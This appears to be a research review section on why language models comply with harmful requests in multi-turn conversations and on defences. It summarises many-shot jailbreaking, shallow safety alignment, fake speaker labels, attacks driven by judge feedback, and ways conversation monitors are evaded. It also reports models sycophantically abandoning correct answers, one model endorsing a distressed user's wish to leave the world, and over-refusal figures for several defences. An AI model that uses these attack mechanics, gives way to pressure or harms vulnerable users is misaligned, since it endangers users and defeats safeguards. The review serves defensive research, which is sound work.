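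Some of the models needed for a better test already exist. Graf and colleagues trained versions of the smaller OLMo model on preference data with and without multi-turn conversations. Running Dai and Patel's test on both would show whether those conversations affect the habit. Testing another version, fine-tuned only to imitate the preferred replies, would show whether any effect depends on training with the rejected replies too.

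### When preference optimisation makes a model give way

Preference optimisation can also make a model easier to sway in conversation. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of them answered correctly. When the user then objected in one of 11 ways, OLMo-3-7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

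The source of the training replies strongly affected how often models gave way to objections. Qwen3-32B wrote many of the preferred replies and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the corresponding rejected ones. The larger model gave way 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo only on pairs from these two models, it gave way 35% of the time. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies lowered the rate to 0.6%. Tülu-3-8B, whose preference data came from a wider pool of models, gave way slightly less often after DPO than before it.

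The same training method raised or lowered the rate depending on who wrote the replies, so the name of a training stage is a poor guide to its effect on later turns. The method could likewise strengthen or weaken the influence of earlier harmless help on refusal.

These results also show that counting examples in the training data can fail to explain a habit. Only 4% of OLMo's preference examples had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of which showed the assistant wrongly giving way. The tendency to give way came from slight differences spread across the whole dataset, and removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce it. A shortage of refusals late in a conversation could likewise matter less than it appears to, and ordinary-looking replies could matter more.

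Switching to a wrong answer is a different failure from complying with a harmful request. In one respect it is the opposite of consistency, because the model abandons its own earlier reply. Perhaps preference optimisation made OLMo attend more to the user's latest message and less to the earlier conversation. That would fit both results, but they come from models of different sizes, and neither experiment tested this explanation.

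### Refusals that depend on their opening words

A model may learn to begin a refusal without learning to avoid the harmful content. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. In such a model, safety training changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to produce an opening such as "I can't help with that". In the paper's experiments, a model without safety training became about as safe as a model with it when simple refusal openings were made more likely. This protection fails easily if something makes the reply open differently.

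The probability of a harmful reply is roughly

P(helpful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model opens helpfully 2% of the time and, when it does, continues with harmful content 90% of the time. It then gives a harmful reply in 1.8% of cases. If the context raises the chance of a helpful opening to 40%, harmful replies rise to 36%. If training had cut the chance of a harmful continuation to 10%, the same context would raise harmful replies to only 4%.

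Safety training may change only the opening of a reply because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict. Once a reply has begun "I can't help with that", even a base model will probably continue it as a refusal, so the training error on the later tokens is small and the model learns little from them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this result for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. If it is right, a model's tendency to carry on as it began also limits how far into a reply its safety training reaches. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason, that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they affect every later prediction.

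The wording of the safety training examples may contribute to the habit. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that most refusals in one safety dataset open with a stock phrase and then give reasons. They fine-tuned base models on ordinary instructions and 256 of these refusals, either with or without the stock phrase. Llama-3.1-8B trained without the phrase answered 2% and 6% of the requests in two harmful test sets, compared with 2% of each when trained with it. It also answered 71% and 60% of the requests in two sets that sounded dangerous but were harmless, up from 39% and 41%. A model can therefore learn to refuse without a fixed opening, but Kim and Kim did not test whether a model trained this way refuses more reliably after a cooperative conversation.

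Later work suggests that the shallowness affects models' behavior more than their ability to detect harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful and harmless replies. The model's internal state at that marker differed between the two kinds of reply, and the difference became clearer the further the reply had gone.

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, still describes current safety training as shallow. Under its method, the model writes an assessment before answering and decides there whether to refuse.

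All of this concerns the opening of the current reply, and the link to earlier replies is an inference. Harmless demonstrations made the finished Gemma and Llama models less compliant. They should have had the opposite effect if earlier friendly answers made a friendly opening more likely and that opening were enough to prevent refusal. Llama also began about half of its refusals with the friendly phrase it had copied from the demonstrations, so it could still refuse after a helpful opening. Shallow alignment therefore explains attacks that force a particular opening better than it explains any general effect of cooperation.

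### Training against many-shot attacks

Training can make a model less likely to follow bad precedents in two ways. It can make harmful behaviour less likely before any demonstrations, which changes the starting level, C, in the power law for many-shot jailbreaking. It can also reduce the effect of each demonstration, which changes the slope, α.

Anthropic tracked the starting probability of a harmful reply, and the slope at which it rose with more demonstrations, through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety training lowered the starting probability but did not reduce the slope. Anthropic then trained directly against the attack, using harmless replies to prompts with up to ten demonstrations, and tested the result with up to 30. The starting probability fell again, but the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model gave a similar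 result, even when such attacks made up half of the training prompts.

The difference matters because a longer prompt can cancel a change in the starting level. With the invented values used earlier (C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0), the typical probability of the harmful reply reaches 54% after 256 demonstrations. Doubling C to 20 raises the number needed to 1,024, which a long context can hold, while halving α to 0.25 raises it to 65,536.

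The worked example of the inference account follows the same pattern. If training made the starting odds a hundred times lower, the chance of compliance after two harmful answers would be 8% instead of 80%, but a third would bring it back to 79%. Each harmful answer multiplies the odds by 90, so an attacker would need only about one more to offset the training.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result. (Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's study.) They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper reply. After this training, adding demonstrations no longer made the harmful reply more likely on three of four test sets. When the prompt contained 48 demonstrations of insulting replies, two AI judges rated 3% and 4% of the original model's replies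 appropriate, compared with 97% and 100% of the fine-tuned model's.

The slope remained on the fourth test set. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work there again at about 256 demonstrations, which would require about four times as much text as they allowed the model.

The trained model could learn a harmless task from examples as well as before, though Anthropic had worried that removing the weakness might damage this ability.

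Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to their training examples, half of which used fake speaker labels inside the user's message. Without these, they say, the training did not generalise beyond the attacks it contained. Length could also explain the difference, because a model might refuse reliably at the lengths it was trained on but less reliably at longer ones. Anthropic trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48.

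Model size may matter too. Arora and colleagues trained toy models on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on text from only one. A little fine-tuning sharply shifted the models' predictions toward that source, but left most of what they had learned about the other four intact, so examples in the prompt could still draw it out. More fine-tuning suppressed that learning as well, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. If real models behave similarly, 4,000 examples could be enough for a model with 8 billion parameters and far too few for a much larger one.

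Arora and colleagues found that Meta's original chat training of Llama 3.1 8B lowered only the starting level. Ackerman and Panickssery trained the same chat model further and flattened most of the slope. The slope therefore depends on the training examples, at least for a small model and prompts of moderate length.

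## What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

A model that refused every request would resist every multi-turn attack, so a low attack success rate means little unless the model still answers harmless requests. Researchers usually check this by asking harmless questions that sound dangerous, and they call each refusal an over-refusal.

Defences also need testing against adaptive attackers, who know which defence is in place and redesign their attack around it. Crescendo is a weaker test because, although it adjusts its messages to the model's replies, it isn't designed around a particular defence.

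### Training with refusals inside conversations

If models comply late in a conversation because their training included few refusals at that stage, adding more should help. *X-Boundary* compares several ways of doing this, all using material from 1,680 multi-turn dialogues written for safety training. It tests supervised fine-tuning, DPO, circuit breaking (which disrupts the activations behind harmful answers), and gradient ascent (which trains the model away from those answers).

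The paper's own method, also called X-Boundary, builds on circuit breaking. It keeps the activations for harmless answers close to their original values. It also pushes the activations for refusals away from those for harmless answers to dangerous-sounding questions, so the model is less likely to confuse the two.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The attack figures are averages over three multi-turn attacks, and the over-refusal figures are averages over four sets of harmless questions.

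| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.2 | 9.4 | 59.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3 | 37.2 | 54.3 |
| DPO | 12.2 | 26.7 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.3 | 18.6 | 62.2 |
| Circuit breaking | 9.0 | 34.8 | 59.8 |
| X-Boundary | 9.2 | 14.8 | 59.8 |

Some of the improvement from supervised fine-tuning probably comes from the model refusing more requests of every kind. On one set of harmless questions, over-refusal rose from 13.7% to 57.3%, so the model refused about half of the questions it used to answer. Refusing half of all requests at random would have cut Crescendo's success rate from 34% to about 17%. The rate actually fell to 8%, so the model had learned to distinguish some harmful requests from harmless ones, but random refusal could account for most of the drop.

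X-Boundary avoids much of this added over-refusal, but on Mistral-7B the average still rose from 12.1% to 19.8%. One of the three test attacks came from the same research as the training dialogues. The other two also succeeded much less often after training, so the training protected against more than one style of attack. All three were existing attacks that nobody had adapted to the new training.

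Every method in this comparison used multi-turn data, so the comparison can't show whether refusals work better inside conversations than in single exchanges. *SaFeR-Steer* provides some further evidence that multi-turn training carries over to new tests. On an outside benchmark, it raised a small model's combined safety score from 0.50 to 0.81 and lowered attack success at every conversation length tested.

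### Training against many-shot patterns, and cleaning the input

Ackerman and Panickssery combined their fine-tuning against many-shot attacks with input cleaning, which removes any speaker markers a user has typed into a message, so a pasted dialogue can't pass as a series of real turns.

Cleaning alone worked well on three sets of harmful questions. With the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised the share of appropriate replies to the longest many-shot prompts from between 54% and 79% to at least 99%. It was less effective against demonstrations of insults, where the share rose from about 4% to 27% according to one judge and from 3% to 46% according to another. With cleaning and fine-tuning together, the share was at least 97% on all four sets.

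These tests assumed an attacker who knew about the cleaning and had changed the prompts to allow for it. Even so, the results may overstate how well cleaning works on larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model resisted the changed prompts partly because it failed to recognise them as dialogues, a difficulty the models in Anthropic's experiments did not have. Cleaning also has no effect on replies the model really wrote, so it can't help when a user gets the model to write a mild insult and then asks for a worse one.

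The fine-tuning reduced over-refusal, and its effect on a standard test of two-turn conversation was too small to distinguish from chance. In long harmless conversations, though, judge models comparing pairs of replies rated the original model's reply better in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's better in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model's replies contained less explanation and fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations in the training data to reduce this change in style.

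### Training the model to ignore irrelevant context

Consistency training uses the model's own good behaviour as the training target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collected harmful requests that a model refused when they stood alone but answered when surrounded by other text, such as a role-play instruction or a long list of harmless requests. They then trained the model to give its original refusal to the longer prompt as well.

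They also tried training the model's internal activations instead of its words. This version minimises

E‖h(longer prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h is the activation during training, h₀ is the activation before training, and E is the average over layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on the model's own refusals cut the average attack success rate on two test sets from 57.5% to 5.7%. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered also fell sharply, from 93.8% to 75.5%. Matching the activations had a smaller effect on both measures, with 38.1% of attacks succeeding and 88.3% of harmless questions answered. The researchers expect that adding examples of harmless questions the model should answer would reduce over-refusal, but they did not include any.

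The tests used single prompts from fixed collections. Some types of surrounding text had appeared in the model's training and others were new, but no attacker adapted to the defence.

Developers could apply the same method to conversations, using a direct request as the plain prompt and the same request after several earlier turns as the longer one. This would train the model to resist the effect of the conversation, whether that effect came from cooperation, precedent or length.

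But some earlier context should change the response, such as a school play that explains a cruel line, or a user's earlier threat to hurt someone. A model trained to ignore everything before the request would handle both cases badly, so someone has to decide which contexts are irrelevant. Consistency training also depends on the model responding well to the direct request. If the model already answers a harmful question when asked directly, the training will teach it to answer that question in every context.

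### Adding a refusal just before the reply

Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, adds a fixed demonstration of an assistant refusing a harmful request to the context, without changing the model's weights. The demonstration goes between the user's latest message and the model's reply.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SafeEnd lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 76.7% to 2.8%. Two multi-turn safety training methods lowered it only to 33.3% and 30.3%. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's success rate on one test set fell from 100% to 0%.

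The defensive demonstration worked far better at the end of the context than at the start or in the middle. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on Llama 63.5% of the time without the demonstration. Adding it lowered the rate to 58.0% at the start of the context, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the end.

Adding up the evidence from earlier replies, as the worked example of the inference account does, can't explain this effect, because one refusal could not outweigh dozens of harmful answers and its position would make no difference. A better explanation is that the model gives more weight to recent text, which fits Dai and Patel's results on the order of demonstrations. But SafeEnd also separates the harmful request from the reply, and that interruption may account for some of the effect.

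The model still followed the user's question. Its average score on seven tests of ordinary ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and the share of harmless requests it refused rose by less than half a percentage point on each of two test sets. For Qwen2.5-7B, that share rose more on one of these sets, from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to each reply.

These figures may misstate the size of the improvement. For Qwen with 32 demonstrations, the paper reports an undefended success rate of 39.5% in its main results but 22.0% in its test of longer prompts, where the rate rises to 39.5% with 256 demonstrations. The paper also used Llama Guard 3 as its judge, which missed many violations when Singhania and colleagues checked it by hand, so the rates near zero may be too low.

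Chen and colleagues leave tests with more adaptive attackers to future work. SafeEnd may also work better on some models than others, since unrelated refusals made only some of the models in Jordan's experiment more cautious.

### Keeping the model near its usual character

For persona drift, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes the model's internal state while it reads and writes. At every token, the method checks the model's position along the Assistant Axis and moves it back if it has fallen below a minimum:

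h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the minimum position. If τ is 10 and the position is 4, the formula moves the activation 6 units towards the assistant end. If the position is 12, the formula leaves the activation unchanged.

Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the average position of the default assistant, so the cap also slightly alters some ordinary replies. They applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

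With the cap, harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a harmful role fell by nearly 60%. Without it, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of them succeeding. The models did as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues used these tests to choose the layers and the minimum, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

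They also replayed conversations in which a model had drifted, with the same user messages. In one, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, it treated the messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

None of the four ability tests measured over-refusal or creative writing, where a user may want the model to leave its usual character. The harmful prompts came from an existing collection, so no attacker had adapted them to the cap. Capping would also do little about a harmful request that follows a series of recipes, because practical help already keeps a model near the assistant end.

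*BarrierSteer* (2026) tested a related defence against an adaptive attack, in which prompts were optimised against the defended model. The defence steers the model's internal state to keep it within a learned safety boundary. Stronger steering reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to zero and often helped against the adaptive attack too, but it made the model somewhat worse at harmless tasks.

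### Monitoring the conversation from outside

A separate program can block a message or reply without changing the model at all. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, adapted a method that engineers use to keep a machine within safe limits. Their filter keeps a running numerical summary of the conversation and updates it after every turn. When a new message arrives, the filter predicts whether the model's reply would be unsafe:

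h = P(unsafe) − P(most likely safe rating)

It blocks the message unless h is below −η, where η is a safety margin. If the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5, h is −0.1, so the message passes when η is 0 but not when η is 0.2. A larger margin therefore blocks more attacks but also more harmless messages.

Hu and colleagues report that the filter balanced safety, helpfulness and over-refusal better than safety training or small guard models did. Gong, Wei and colleagues (*D-Judge*, 2026) found a smaller benefit when they tested the filter on GPT-4o. Five multi-turn attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average without a defence and 50.2% with the filter. Qwen3Guard, a classifier that judges each turn separately, reduced the rate to 40.4%.

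A monitor that follows the whole conversation is therefore not always better than one that doesn't. The released filter's training data may explain part of the result, since it came from four attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, according to *TRACE* (2026).

Judging turns separately has a basic weakness, because several harmless answers can add up to harmful instructions. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnGate, a monitor that reads the model's proposed reply together with the earlier conversation and looks for the first reply that would give the user enough information to cause harm. TurnGate could work even if earlier cooperation has no effect on the model, because it assesses what the user has already obtained.

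To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues marked the turn at which each harmful conversation became dangerous. They also included similar harmless conversations so that it would not learn to block every curious question. They report that TurnGate detected harmful intent much better than earlier monitors, with few needless refusals, and that it worked on new subjects, models and attack methods. Using unfamiliar attack methods makes the test harder, but it doesn't measure how well TurnGate works against an attacker who is trying to get past it.

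### Disrupting the attacker's feedback

Automated attacks often use a judge model to score how harmful a reply is, then rewrite the next message according to the score. D-Judge, a defence developed by Gong and colleagues, rewords each reply so that it means the same but sounds more harmful, which misleads the attacker's judge about how well the attack is going.

D-Judge reduced the average success rate of the five attacks from 58.3% to 8.6%. Gong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's original reply was harmful, so the rewording could not hide successes. They also tested attacks adapted to the defence. The strongest of the five succeeded 17.0% of the time when its judge took possible rewording into account, and 30.8% of the time with a different adjustment, compared with 73.0% against an undefended model.

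D-Judge does not train the model to refuse, so its success suggests that these attacks depend heavily on feedback. Feedback may not explain the whole drop, because the reworded replies could also influence the model if they enter its context.

The defence offers only narrow protection. A person reading the replies can still tell what they mean, and Gong and colleagues say the defence is unlikely to stop attacks prepared in advance on another model. With the defence, GPT-4's score on a conversation test fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, although it followed precise instructions about as well as before. Replies also take longer, and ordinary users receive answers worded to sound more harmful than they are.

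### What safety tests should report

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* points out that safety tests typically use isolated requests, although people use chat models in conversation. To measure the conversation's effect, a developer could send the same harmful request under four conditions.

| What comes before the request | What a difference from the direct request would suggest |
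|---|---|
| Nothing (the direct request) | This is the baseline |
| A harmless question, which the model answers | General cooperation or dilution |
| A milder request of the same kind, which the model answers | Precedent |
| Another harmful request, which the model refuses | A lasting effect of refusal |

The final request should have the same wording and get the same number of tries in every condition, and the judge should not see the earlier conversation. A fifth condition with neutral filler would help separate these effects from the effect of conversation length.

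Developers should also test harmless requests that sound dangerous under the same conditions. Most of the over-refusal tests described here use single questions, so they could miss a defence that makes a model refuse too often late in a conversation.

Studies should report the model's own refusals separately from blocks by external filters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model complies with 10% of harmful requests made directly and 30% of the same requests when they follow a milder one, and that a filter stops 90% of the harmful replies. Users then receive harmful replies to 1% of the direct requests and 3% of the others. A tester would need about 770 conversations per condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but only about 60 to detect the difference in the model's own compliance. The combined rate still matters because it measures how often harmful replies reach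 users.

For longer conversations, *SaFeR-Steer* reports the share that remain safe through eight turns. The usual formula for such a survival rate is

S(8) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d₈/n₈),

where n₁ is the number of conversations that were still safe before the first turn, d₁ is the number that failed at that turn, and so on. If 5% of the remaining conversations fail at every turn, only 66% last through all eight, even though the model is no weaker at the end than at the start. Developers should therefore publish the failure rate at each turn as well. A rising rate could mean that refusal is weakening, but only if the requests do not also become harder to recognise as harmful, as they do in many attacks.

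Developers' own figures on long conversations need the same kind of baseline. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its models are over 95% reliable in such conversations. To show whether the length or content of those conversations weakened the safeguards, OpenAI would also have to report how reliable the models were when they received the same final messages without the earlier conversation.
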